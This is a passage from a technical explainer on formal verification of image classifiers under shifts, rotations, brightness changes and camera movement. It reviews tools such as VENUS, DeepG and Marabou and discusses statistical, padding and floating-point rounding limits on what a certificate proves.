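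In the earlier example, a line through the sample at t = 0.4 can have any slope from −1.5 to −1. The mean of the samples is 0.5, to the right of 0.4, so the line's value at the mean is highest when the slope is −1. This gives 0.76 − t, the same line as before. The printed formula gives a slope of −1.5 instead, which looks like a misprint. For shifts in two directions, three samples determine a plane, and the tool tries all suitable sets of three.

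Super-DeepG corrects the line by dividing the range into equal parts and bounding the gap on all of them at once, instead of repeatedly splitting the worst part. It can also process all the pixels in parallel.

For MNIST rotations of up to 30° in pieces of 1°, both tools certified 98 of 100 images, but DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40, a reported speed-up of 526 times. DeepG ran on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics processor, so the speed-up reflects the hardware as well as the new formulas. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, both tools certified 65% of images, and the time fell from 40 minutes to 7.6 seconds. Using more than ten samples per piece brought no significant gain.

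In these tests, simple lines on short pieces also did better than more elaborate enclosures on long ones. With pieces of 6°, Super-DeepG certified 86 of the 98 correctly classified MNIST digits, while Batten and colleagues had reported 91 with their two lines. With pieces of 1°, Super-DeepG certified all 98 and took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with the 28.3 seconds they had reported on an ordinary processor.

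FGV is still faster on networks trained for it. On one such network for MNIST, the two tools certified about the same share of images, but FGV took 0.002 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.17. The difference between the tools matters more for a network already trained by someone else. Cohen and colleagues took such a network from the 2024 verification competition and tested it on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The network had no special training for geometric changes and classified 59 of the 100 test images correctly. The table gives each tool's best result out of all 100 images.

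| Range | FGV | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 5° | 10% | 18% in 3.7 s |
| Scaling up to 2% | 35% in 13 s | 36% in 4.3 s |
| Shear up to 2% | 47% in 9 s | 48% in 3.2 s |

Super-DeepG clearly certified more images than FGV only for rotation, where FGV ran out of memory when the pieces became smaller. Even there, Super-DeepG did not certify 41 of the 59 correctly classified images. Its verifier propagates bounds and does not search for counterexamples, so these results do not show how many of the 41 the network would misclassify after a rotation.

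## What the tests found

The 2018 paper includes one experiment, on a small network for MNIST digits. Its counts are inconsistent in places and provide little evidence of how robust classifiers are. Later studies with clearer designs tested camera movements, brightness and contrast changes on airport pictures, and controllers that act on images.

### The 2018 experiment

Kouvaros and Lomuscio used the network with three 15 × 15 kernels described earlier. They give its size as 1,481 nodes, although the layers they describe contain 745 units, or 1,529 with the input pixels. It was 93% accurate on MNIST, which is low for that dataset. They chose 100 images that the network classified correctly and gave VENUS 200 seconds for each image and range.

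The paper lists how many images VENUS settled and how many of those were robust. The other settled images had violations, and VENUS ran out of time on the images it did not settle. The table shows the main rows, with the average time for settled images in the last column.

| Transformation | Range | Robust | Violated | Out of time | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | up to 1 pixel | 0 | 5 | 95 | 48 |
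| Shift | up to 3 pixels | 0 | 63 | 37 | 15 |
| Shift | up to 9 pixels | 0 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Subsampling | factors 2 to 3 | 0 | 97 | 3 | 2 |
| Subsampling | factors 2 to 9 | 7 | 89 | 4 | 3 |
| Zooming | factors 2 to 3 | 4 | 90 | 6 | 3 |
| Zooming | factors 2 to 7 | 2 | 95 | 3 | 4 |
| Zooming | factors 2 to 9 | 7 | 89 | 4 | 3 |
| Brightness and contrast | narrowest | 2 | 98 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Brightness and contrast | widest | 0 | 97 | 3 | 5.5 |

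VENUS certified no image for any range of shifts, and at most two for any range of brightness and contrast changes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that the network is brittle "even for small transformational changes to the input". For the smallest shifts, this conclusion is based on five images, because VENUS ran out of time on the other 95.

VENUS settled more images when the range was larger. Kouvaros and Lomuscio suggest this is because Gurobi has optimisations that apply only in some cases. A simpler explanation is that the solver can stop at the first counterexample, and a range with 361 shifts usually contains more counterexamples than one with nine. To certify an image, the solver has to rule out every shift in the range, which it never managed within 200 seconds. The experiment therefore shows that VENUS could find failures under shifts, but not that it could prove robustness to them.

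### Counts that cannot all be right

The table's subsampling results are inconsistent. An image that fails for one range of factors must also fail for any larger range that contains it. VENUS found violations in 97 images for factors of 2 to 3, so at most three images can be robust for factors of 2 to 9, but the table lists seven.

The zooming results have the same problem. With 95 violations for factors of 2 to 7, at most five images can be robust for factors of 2 to 9 or 2 to 11, yet the table again lists seven for each. The results for shifts and for brightness and contrast do not have this problem.

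The contradictions could come from a misprint, a noise radius that differed between rows, or an error in the solver's answers, for example because the constant M was too small. The published numbers do not show which, so the counts for scaling are unreliable.

### What the network was asked to recognise

VENUS zooms in on the top left corner of the image, so even correct counts for zooming would be weak evidence of how the network handles larger digits. At factor 9, the network receives only a 4 × 4 corner that is normally blank, so nearly every digit becomes the same black picture.

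The network gives the black picture one label, so a digit with a blank corner can be robust for factors of 2 to 9 only if it already has that label. In a balanced set of 100 images, about ten would. The count therefore mostly reflects which label the network gives to black. None of the scaling ranges includes factors between 1 and 2, so the experiment did not test slightly larger or smaller digits.

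The largest shifts are also hard to interpret, because a digit that moves further than its blank border loses part of its strokes.

For brightness and contrast, the paper gives the narrowest range as [0.01, 0.03] × [0.99, 1.01] but does not label the two intervals. If the first is the brightness ν and pixel values run from 0 to 1, no pixel changes by more than 0.04. It would be surprising if such a small change altered the labels of 98 out of 100 correctly classified digits. If the intervals instead follow the order in which the paper introduces the parameters, the contrast factor μ is at most 0.03. The digit then almost disappears into a white background, so a changed label would not indicate a fault in the network.

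Another possible explanation is that noise caused some or all of the 98 violations. The construction includes a noise layer for every transformation, and the paper does not report the layer's radius ρ. If ρ was the variance of the image, as Kouvaros and Lomuscio propose, it would be around 0.1 for a typical digit. Noise of that size can fool many MNIST networks that had ordinary training, even with no change in brightness.

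### Retraining on the counterexamples

Kouvaros and Lomuscio also tested whether the images that VENUS generates can improve a network. They trained a network on the 60,000 MNIST training images and measured an accuracy of 19% on transformed digits. They then added more than 10,000 transformed images from VENUS to the training set and retrained the network, which raised the accuracy to 26%.

Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so both results are poor. The experiment also lacks a comparison with training on 10,000 randomly transformed images. Training on shifted or brightened images usually improves accuracy on such images, and random ones take much less computation to produce than solutions to a MILP. So the gain of seven percentage points does not show that a verifier is useful for training.

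The method does not depend on these counts. In the experiment, VENUS built the constraints for all four kinds of transformation, passed them to Gurobi and got answers, often within seconds. Kouvaros and Lomuscio report that VENUS was less effective on larger networks.

A more recent test suggests that the lack of certificates for shifts came more from this network and encoding than from MNIST classifiers in general. Cohen and colleagues used Super-DeepG to certify 98 of 100 digits for all shifts of up to one pixel in both directions, including fractional ones. Their network had about 9,600 ReLUs, compared with 588 in the 2018 network, and had been trained to resist pixel noise. Super-DeepG divided the range of shifts into 100 squares and took 1.34 seconds per image on a graphics processor. It used linear bounds on the interpolated pixels, so it needed no noise layer or binary variables.

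### Objects on an airport runway

Elboher and colleagues tested brightness and contrast changes on a prototype classifier from Airbus, which had recorded video on 400 flights over two years. The classifier is meant to recognise objects in front of a taxiing aircraft, and labels each 32 × 32 pixel greyscale picture "aircraft", "vehicle", "person" or "negative" (no object). It has about 8,000 ReLUs and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures (85.3%) correctly. Airbus does not intend to use this version in real aircraft.

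The researchers put a brightness or contrast layer in front of the network and ran Marabou, a complete verifier, on the 1,145 correctly classified pictures. Marabou had up to 6.25 hours for each question and 80 hours for each picture. The brightness and noise results exclude 48 pictures whose analysis took too long, which leaves 1,097.

| Change | Certified | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
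| Brightness, up to 0.1 either way | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 either way | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, factor 0.9 to 1.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, factor 0.5 to 1.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast, factor 0.1 to 1.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Pixel noise of 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Pixel noise of 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise of 0.05 with brightness up to 0.4 | 69 | 533 | 495 |

Marabou certified 87% of the 1,097 pictures for brightness changes of up to 0.5. The share would still be 84% even if all 48 excluded pictures were violations. Marabou certified 73% for contrast factors from 0.5 to 1.5.

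Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast changes. Part of this follows from the definitions, because noise of up to 0.05 includes every brightness change of up to 0.05. The size of the gap is more informative, because the network withstood brightness changes far more often than noise one-tenth as large. But for noise of 0.05, the tests left nearly half of the pictures unsettled. They proved that 30% fail and 21% are robust, so the true share of robust pictures could be as high as 70%.

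Having one unknown also made certification faster. A certificate for brightness took 70 to 84 seconds on average, while a certificate for noise of 0.1 took 1,887 seconds.

To save time, the researchers used the same nesting of ranges that reveals the contradictions in the 2018 table. For contrast, they first tested factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The 839 pictures that passed needed no tests on the four narrower ranges, and the 306 that failed needed none on the four wider ones. Nine ranges per picture made 10,305 possible contrast tests, of which Marabou had to run only 3,915.

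These certificates leave out clipping, so many of the pictures Marabou checked for the widest ranges differ from what a camera or image editor would produce. The widest contrast range also includes pictures with a tenth of the original contrast, in which people may find the object hard to see.

### Moving the camera

A camera that turns or moves changes the picture's perspective, which no combination of shifts, rotations and scalings can reproduce. If the camera photographs a flat surface from two positions, a homography is the map that takes each point in one picture to the point in the other that shows the same spot. It has the form of an affine transformation divided by an expression that varies across the picture, which makes distant parts of the surface look smaller:

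u = (h₁₁u₀ + h₁₂v₀ + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u₀ + h₃₂v₀ + h₃₃),

with a similar formula for v.

Yaw, which means turning the camera to the left or right, gives a simple example. After a turn by the angle ψ, a pixel x places to the right of the centre takes its value from the horizontal position

f × (f sin ψ + x cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − x sin ψ),

where f is the focal length measured in pixels. If f = 100 and ψ = 5°, the source point is 8.7 pixels away for the central pixel, 11.4 for a pixel 50 places to the right and 10.5 for one 50 places to the left. The picture stretches as well as moving sideways.

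The formula for turning the camera on the spot is valid for any scene, but the formulas for changing its position require a flat surface, such as a traffic sign, a road marking or a runway. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives these formulas for six kinds of camera movement and encloses each pixel's curve between straight lines, extending the method of Batten and colleagues. VENUS then checks the network on the resulting set of pictures.

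The researchers used 100 images from each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The table shows the percentage of images that VENUS certified with one network per dataset. The angles run from 0° to 5° in one direction, and the distances from 0 to 1 metre.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
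| Pitch (turning up or down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Under the paper's assumptions, roll is an ordinary rotation of the picture and sideways movement is a shear. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, VENUS certified the most images for these two movements. The researchers suggest that training on transformed pictures often includes such affine changes. Movements measured in metres mean little for MNIST, because nobody photographed these digits from a known distance. The effect of a one-metre movement depends on the camera height and focal length the researchers assumed.

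VENUS certified none of the 600 cases for the traffic-sign network, but 178 of them timed out and so were left undecided. Two cases timed out on CIFAR-10 and none on MNIST. VENUS certified 7% of images for yaw on the CIFAR-10 network in the table and 6% on a wider one. However, half of the wider network's cases timed out, compared with 1% for the network in the table.

A case that VENUS settled without a certificate isn't always a real failure. Some of the counterexamples may be spurious, as in the tests by Batten and colleagues. Images that the network misclassified from the start also cannot count as robust.

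On MNIST, the certified share fell from 76% for yaw of up to 1° to 57% for 3°, 25% for 5° and 0% for 10°. The network probably does fail more often as the camera turns further, but the straight lines around the pixel curves also become looser over a wider range, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the drop.

A certificate also depends on the program that produces it. In April 2026, the researchers corrected the code for the bounds by adding a term that had been missing from the Lipschitz constant. If this constant is too small, a line can end up on the wrong side of a pixel's curve, and the verifier may then certify a network that fails.

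### Is the runway visible?

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* also reports the runway test mentioned earlier, with certificates for 16% of the pictures at 10 cm and 1% at 1°. The classifier's answer can help a pilot decide whether to continue the approach or climb away. The classifier is a small residual network for pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. It classified 594 of the test pictures correctly and 62 incorrectly. Its training included random rotations, shifts and changes of perspective, but no method designed to make robustness provable.

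The paper does not report how many of the uncertified pictures were violations and how many were timeouts. A rough calculation suggests that many of them may not be real failures. If the camera is 100 metres above the ground, a sideways movement of 10 cm shifts each pixel in a 32 × 32 picture by at most about 0.016 pixels. A shift that small should rarely change the label.

The tolerance of the bounds may be part of the problem. In the tests on the three datasets, the researchers allowed an error of 0.01 when correcting each line, which can loosen every pixel's bounds by that much on both sides. If they used the same tolerance for the runway pictures, the enclosure for a 10 cm movement may have been mostly this slack, making it similar to a ball of pixel noise.

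A 1° rotation has a larger effect. With a 60° field of view, it moves the centre of a 32 × 32 picture by about half a pixel. This may be why VENUS certified only 1% of the pictures for rotations, but the result does not show how many of the rest the network would misclassify.

### Larger networks, weaker guarantees

Most of the networks in these tests are small and take images of about 32 × 32 pixels. Cohen and colleagues also used the larger images of TinyImageNet, but tested rotation, scaling and shear on them, not shifts. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, tested much larger networks by using a method that does not guarantee its results.

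The H²V method treats the network's output as a function of the transformation's parameters and searches for its lowest value. If there are several parameters, it first arranges their combinations along a Hilbert curve, a single winding line that fills the whole range, so that the search has only one dimension. To bound the output between two tested points, H²V uses a Hölder constant, which limits how fast the output can change along the curve and plays the same role as a Lipschitz constant.

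H²V estimates this constant during the search instead of proving a value for it, which is risky, as the brightness network from the beginning shows. The network's margin is the distance between ν and 2.5, minus 0.2, so it is 0.3 at both ν = 2 and ν = 3. The margin changes by at most 1 per unit of brightness. With this constant, the lower bound halfway between the two points is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which equals the true margin there. If a search estimated the constant as 0.5, the bound would be 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, and the search would wrongly report that the label never changes.

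Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that H²V's search can stop at a local minimum and give an incorrect result. They call the method "validation", and Cohen and colleagues class it as unsound. A positive result is therefore not a certificate, though it is stronger evidence than a few random tests. H²V can, however, handle large networks for ImageNet photographs, and Zhang and colleagues also applied it to video classifiers.

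### Controllers that act on images

A controller that steers from camera images sometimes has to change its output when the picture changes, for example when a pole tips to the left. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) therefore ask which states the whole system can reach.

The tests used three standard control tasks in simulation. CartPole is a cart that balances a pole, Pendulum is a single swinging arm, and Acrobot has two linked arms. In each task, a neural network with six fully connected layers receives a colour picture of up to 100 × 100 pixels and chooses the next action.

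Earlier methods transform the whole picture at once, but here the parts of a scene move in different ways. Estornell and colleagues give each part its own mask, a picture α that is 1 where the part covers the background and 0 elsewhere. When the part moves, interpolation produces values in between. A pixel with one moving part then has the value

(1 − α) × background + α × colour of the part.

With a white background of brightness 1 and an arm of brightness 0.2, a pixel's brightness is 1 − 0.8α, where α is the fraction of the pixel that the arm covers. As the arm turns, α follows a curve, which DeepG bounds above and below with straight lines. If several parts overlap, the formula contains products of unknowns, and a second tool replaces these products with linear bounds.

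The verifier starts from a range of states, such as an arm angle between 40° and 45°. It bounds the pictures these states can produce, then the actions the controller can take, and finally the states that can follow. This gives a box that is certain to contain every possible next state, which the verifier uses as the starting range for the next step.

The method produced useful boxes several steps ahead for all three tasks. According to Estornell and colleagues, earlier methods could not produce a sound box for even one step of CartPole or Acrobot under geometric transformations. Bounding a picture of 100 × 100 pixels took 4 seconds for Pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot.

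The boxes become looser with every step because each one contains states that the system cannot reach, and the next calculation has to include them. The effect was strongest for Acrobot's second arm, whose position depends on both joints. Larger pictures also tended to give looser boxes. This may be because they are harder to bound, but each picture size had its own controller, and the controllers may have behaved differently.

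Proving that a pole stays upright would require every box up to the chosen time to lie within the safe angles. Such a proof would hold for the simulation, where the equations of motion are known and the scene divides into parts. A proof for a real robot would also require showing that the camera's pictures and the robot's movements stay within the bounds of the simulated ones.

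## What a certificate establishes about a classifier

A certificate from a sound verifier proves that no transformation within a given range changes the label the classifier assigns to one image, under fixed rules for padding and interpolation. Whether the classifier will be as robust in use also depends on how the test images were chosen, how closely the transformation formula matches the changes a real camera produces, and how the computer rounds its numbers.

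### Proofs, counterexamples and timeouts

A certificate proves that no brightness value in a given range changes an image's label, whereas random tests can only put a probable upper limit on the share of values that do. Suppose a tester tries N random values from the range and the label never changes. If a share p of the range changes the label, the chance of missing all of those values is (1 − p)ᴺ. For 1,000 tests and a share of one in a million, that chance is 99.9%. After N passes, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N, so showing that p is below one in a million takes about three million tests.

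How much a small share of failing parameter values matters depends on where the values come from. If brightness varies at random from picture to picture, a classifier that fails at one in a million brightness values will rarely cause trouble. But an attacker can search for a failing value, and a camera mounted at a slight tilt may produce the same failing angle in every picture.

A genuine counterexample is as conclusive as a certificate and easier to check, because anyone can run the network on the transformed image and look at the label without trusting the verifier. A certificate means that the verifier searched for a counterexample and found none, so the user has to trust that the search was complete.

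The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 on formal methods for neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2023) lists "a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result" as the possible outcomes. A timeout is an inconclusive result, so it doesn't show whether the image is robust. Counting timeouts as failures gives a valid lower bound on the share of robust images, but leaving them out can be badly misleading. In the 2018 experiment, VENUS found violations in five images for the smallest shifts and ran out of time on the other 95. None of the five settled images were robust, but the true share across all 100 could have been anything from 0% to 95%.

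### From 100 images to a larger collection

In the tests of camera movements, VENUS certified 61 of 100 MNIST digits for a roll of up to 5°. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* counts a case as robust only if the network's original answer was correct, so the network classifies these 61 digits correctly for any roll in that range. The count is a lower bound, because some of the other 39 may also be robust.

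If the 100 digits are a random sample, they also tell us something about the collection they came from. Let q be the share of digits in the whole collection that this verifier would certify with the same settings. The share in a random sample of 100 typically differs from q by about √(q(1 − q)/100), its standard deviation. A 95% interval consists of all the values of q for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard deviations:

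|0.61 − q| ≤ 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/100).

The two sides are almost equal at q = 0.51 and again at q = 0.70, so the interval runs from about 51% to 70%. Even if VENUS had certified all 100 digits, we could be 95% confident only that it would certify at least 97% of the collection.

Adding images narrows the interval slowly, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. Estimating the 61% to within one percentage point would require running VENUS on about 9,100 digits. At the average of 50 seconds per digit, that would take about five days on the researchers' laptop. The same number of CIFAR-10 images, at about 32 minutes each, would take about 200 days.

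The calculation assumes that the images are independent random draws, which is often doubtful. The homography paper states that it used 100 images from each test set, but not how the researchers picked them. Kouvaros and Lomuscio chose only images that their network had classified correctly, so the shares they report apply only to such images. Frames from the same video are often not independent, because neighbouring frames look much alike. If a test set contains 1,000 frames in groups of ten near-copies, it carries little more information than 100 separate pictures, and the interval should be about three times as wide as the one the formula gives.

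Even a perfect random sample supports conclusions only about the source it was drawn from. The interval for MNIST applies to further digits that the same people might have written and the same equipment might have scanned, but it gives no information about digits on a crumpled receipt. Similarly, certificates for pictures from one airport in clear weather give no information about another airport in fog. According to ISO/IEC, the guarantees of a single certificate "do not extend to other samples in the dataset". Statistical methods can extend the results to the rest of the dataset, but extending them to another camera or place requires new images from that camera or place.

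A system could avoid this inference by verifying each picture as the camera takes it, so that the certificate would apply to the picture being classified. The fastest geometric verifiers take well under a second for a small picture, but a camera that takes 30 pictures per second leaves only about 0.03 seconds for each. Even if verification were fast enough, the certified label could still be wrong.

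### What lies beyond the edge of the picture

When a camera turns, part of the scene leaves the picture on one side and something new appears on the other. The verifier has only the original picture, so it fills the gap according to a padding rule. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* repeats one of its CIFAR-10 tests, in which the camera turns sideways, with five padding rules to show how much the rule matters. The table shows the percentage of pictures that VENUS certified under each rule.

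| Turn | Black | Grey | Repeat the edge | Mirror the picture | Wrap around |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2.5° | 34 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 35 |
| up to 5° | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

If all the runs used the same 100 pictures, at least eight of those pictures got a certificate for the smaller turn when the padding repeated the edge pixels but not when it was black. The padding fills only one or two columns of the picture, because with a 60° field of view, a 2.5° turn moves a 32-pixel-wide picture by about 1.2 pixels.

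The researchers attribute the difference to the hard edges of black or grey borders, which look unlike the images the network was trained on. VENUS still certified none of the traffic sign images with mirrored padding. For the larger rotation, the padding rules differ by at most two images, which is too few to rank them.

None of the five rules produces what a real camera would record. A better test crops the network's input from the middle of a larger photograph and lets the transformation use the pixels outside the crop. For shifts, the constraints in earlier sections stay the same, because the pixels outside the crop are known numbers, like those inside it, and take the place of the padding.

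### Depth, shadows and resizing

When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift further in the picture than distant ones, an effect called parallax. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 10 cm sideways, an object 10 metres away shifts by 10 pixels and a background 100 metres away shifts by only 1 pixel. The object therefore uncovers a strip of background 9 pixels wide, which even a larger original photograph would not show. The homography method leaves out parallax and objects that block the view as the camera moves, and it assumes that software has already corrected lens distortion.

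These assumptions suit a road marking or a runway seen from above, but not a pedestrian between parked cars. A certificate for camera movement in such a scene would cover pictures of a flat poster of the street, and a real camera could produce pictures that the certificate doesn't cover. Shadows cause a similar problem because their outlines move across the scene with the sun. Snow and lens flare add patterns that are not in the original picture.

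The software between the camera and the network matters too. Networks with small inputs usually receive a shrunken version of a larger photograph, and moving the camera shifts the photograph before the software shrinks it. For example, if the software shrinks a row of six camera pixels, (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), to three by averaging neighbouring pairs, the network receives (0, 0.5, 0). If the photograph shifts one pixel to the right, the row becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and the network receives (0, 0, 0.5).

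One camera pixel is half a network pixel, so a verifier that starts from the reduced picture would check interpolated shifts of up to half a pixel, from (0, 0.5, 0) to (0, 0.25, 0.25). This range doesn't include the picture the network receives. If the classifier changes its label when the last pixel exceeds 0.3, the verifier certifies it even though the label changes on that picture.

Averaging is linear, so the verifier can avoid this error by shifting the large picture first and then including the averaging as an extra layer in front of the network. Compression is harder to include, because it rounds numbers in ways that depend on the picture. The safest evidence comes from moving the real camera by known amounts, recording the pictures that reach the network and checking whether they lie inside the verified set.

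### When the solver accepts 0.99999 as 1

A MILP solver works with rounded numbers, so it accepts a binary variable that is very close to 0 or 1. A typical tolerance is 10⁻⁵. Combined with a large M, this small allowance can have a big effect. In the ReLU constraints of Kouvaros and Lomuscio, a unit that is off has δ = 1, and the constraint y ≤ M(1 − δ) forces its output to be 0. If M is a million and the solver accepts δ = 0.99999, the constraint becomes

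y ≤ 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10.

A unit with an input of −3 can then output 10, although the real network would output 0. With M = 3, the same tolerance allows an output of at most 0.00003. Tight constants therefore make the answer more reliable as well as faster to find.

An allowance of this kind only adds solutions, so it leads to spurious counterexamples, which the user can detect by running the real network on them. Rounding inside the solver can also remove a solution. The solver then reports that no counterexample exists when there is one, and the user has no simple way to notice that the certificate is false.

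### Certificates that rounding can break

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. In the common 64-bit format, adding 2,020 to 10²⁰ leaves 10²⁰ unchanged, so 10²⁰ + 2,020 − 10²⁰ gives 0. Subtracting first gives 2,020. A verifier and the program that runs the network may add the same numbers in different orders.

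Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding error can break certificates for ordinary trained networks. They tested MIPVerify, a complete MILP-based verifier, with pixel noise. They dimmed each image it had certified until it could only just certify the result. They then used MIPVerify to find the worst image in the pixel-noise ball, where the correct class was barely ahead, and made tiny random changes to that image until rounding error changed the predicted label.

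They did this for 32 MNIST digits and 32 CIFAR-10 pictures, each with five methods of computing a convolution. In 82 of the 320 cases, the running network misclassified a picture inside the certified ball. The number of failures varied widely between methods, and 32 came from Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors. A certificate can therefore hold for a network on one computer and fail for the same weights on another.

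Jia and Rinard deliberately looked for near-ties, so their results do not imply that a quarter of all certificates are false. Their search succeeded in all 35 cases in which the correct class led by less than 0.00000083 on the worst picture, and the largest lead it overcame was 0.00032. If the correct class leads by 0.1 throughout the range, rounding errors of this size cannot change the label. CROWN, a looser verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones, so its looser bounds protected it from these errors.

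The danger is greater if the person who supplies the network wants to deceive the verifier. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents small networks in which very large numbers cancel. The running network adds them in an order that preserves a small remainder, but the solver's arithmetic loses it. The verifier then misses a whole region of inputs with a different label. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for every tested setting of the basic design, with each of three solvers.

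Zombori and colleagues also showed how to hide such a component in a working MNIST classifier. It activates when the top left pixel exceeds 0.05, which never happens in MNIST because that pixel is always black. They studied pixel noise, but a transformation could also activate the component. For example, increasing the brightness by 0.06 would do so by raising every black pixel above 0.05. A verifier with the same weakness could certify the classifier for brightness changes of up to 0.1 even though its label changes for more than a third of that range.

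### Making the arithmetic safe

A simple precaution against rounding error is to require the correct class to lead by at least τ. In the MILP, the condition for a rival class j becomes s₇ ≤ sⱼ + τ plus the usual big-M term, so near-ties count as violations. For an ordinary network, a τ well above the usual rounding error makes false certificates much less likely. Jia and Rinard warn that this margin proves nothing without a proven bound on the rounding error, because a malicious designer can enlarge both the scores and the errors.

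Directed rounding provides such a limit for the verifier's own calculations. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With two decimal places, it would store one third as the interval from 0.33 to 0.34. Multiplying this interval by three gives 0.99 to 1.02, which still contains the true value of 1. The intervals grow with every step, so the verifier may fail to certify some robust images, but rounding cannot make it certify one that is not robust.

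Few tools round safely in a consistent way. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, July 2026) reports preliminary tests in which several leading verifiers gave unsound results because of rounding. The verifier PyRAT uses directed rounding on CPUs but loses its guarantee on GPUs, because the library it uses there doesn't let programs control the rounding. The paper proposes JET, a GPU solver that rounds safely throughout and handles ReLUs without binary variables by splitting the variables' ranges directly.

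The network in use computes a rounded score, which may lie slightly outside correct bounds on the exact score. The verifier therefore also has to allow for the network's rounding errors, which depend on the hardware and the order of the additions. Jia and Rinard suggest that sound verifiers should list the implementations for which their results hold. An exact MILP solver that calculates with fractions would not remove this problem, because common deep-learning software does not run the network in exact arithmetic.

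Using integer arithmetic in the network is a cleaner solution. As long as the numbers stay within the computer's range, adding integers gives the same result in any order, so the verifier and the running program can compute exactly the same values. However, the designer has to round the weights and intermediate values to a coarse grid, and researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

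For an honestly trained network, the choice of padding or a missing resizing step will usually matter more than rounding. Programming errors can too, such as the missing term in the homography work that was corrected in 2026. For a network from an untrusted supplier, rounding is a security problem, and a certificate from an ordinary floating-point solver gives little protection.

### Guarantees from random samples

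Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of certificate, which works for networks of any size. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed version that applies many random transformations to a picture, runs the original network on each result and returns the most common label. If the random transformations are large compared with the one under study, the vote cannot shift much.

For brightness, suppose the smoothed classifier adds a random amount to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the network then answers "7". If someone brightens the picture by ν beforehand, the bell curve moves by ν. In the worst case, the probability of "7" falls to

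Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |ν|/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. This stays above one half, and "7" keeps its majority, as long as |ν| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Nobody knows p exactly, so the certificate relies on an estimate. Suppose the network answers "7" for all of 1,000 random changes. If p were below 0.9931, this would happen less than one time in a thousand. So with σ = 0.2, the label stays the same for brightness changes of up to 0.2 × 2.46 = 0.49, with 99.9% confidence.

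This calculation runs the network 1,000 times and needs no constraints for it. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still fail at some brightness in the range. Getting the guarantee therefore means using the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each picture. The calculation also has a 0.1% chance of error. Cohen and colleagues rule out randomised smoothing for their runway detector because it does not give the deterministic guarantees they need.

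The argument also requires that two changes in a row have the same effect as a single one. Brightness changes meet this requirement only if no pixel values are clipped, because darkening a picture that was brightened to white does not restore it. Rotations fail it because of interpolation, so their certificates must also allow for interpolation error. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* points out that smoothing methods can handle moving cameras in scenes that are not flat, but require a three-dimensional point cloud of the scene.

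### Classifiers that cannot react to a shift

A designer can also build a network whose output does not depend on the position of an object. A convolution applies the same kernel everywhere, so with wrap-around padding, shifting the picture shifts the convolution's output by the same amount. If the network then adds up the values in that output, the total stays the same. This proof covers every picture and every whole-pixel shift, and it doesn't require a solver.

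The argument for shift invariance fails with ordinary pooling. Max-pooling in blocks of two turns the row (0, 1, 1, 0) into (1, 1), with a total of 2. Shifted one place to the right, the row becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), which pools to (0, 1), with a total of 1. If the network instead takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, including the pair that joins the two ends, both rows give a total of 3. This restores the invariance but requires a larger grid and more computation.

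With wrap-around padding, a classifier can be invariant to shifts for every picture and still give different pictures different labels, because shifting loses nothing. The earlier argument that global robustness to shifts forces a classifier to give every picture the same label relied on black padding, which gradually erases the picture. Because the guarantee depends on wrap-around padding, it does not quite apply to real cameras. A real shift brings in new scenery at one edge instead of the column that left at the other, so the total can change. A verifier is again needed to find out by how much.

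Alias-free networks extend the idea to fractional shifts, though not to bilinear ones. None of these designs protects against changes in brightness or contrast. They also remove information about an object's position even when the task depends on it, as it does when predicting a steering angle.

### What standards and aviation guidance ask for

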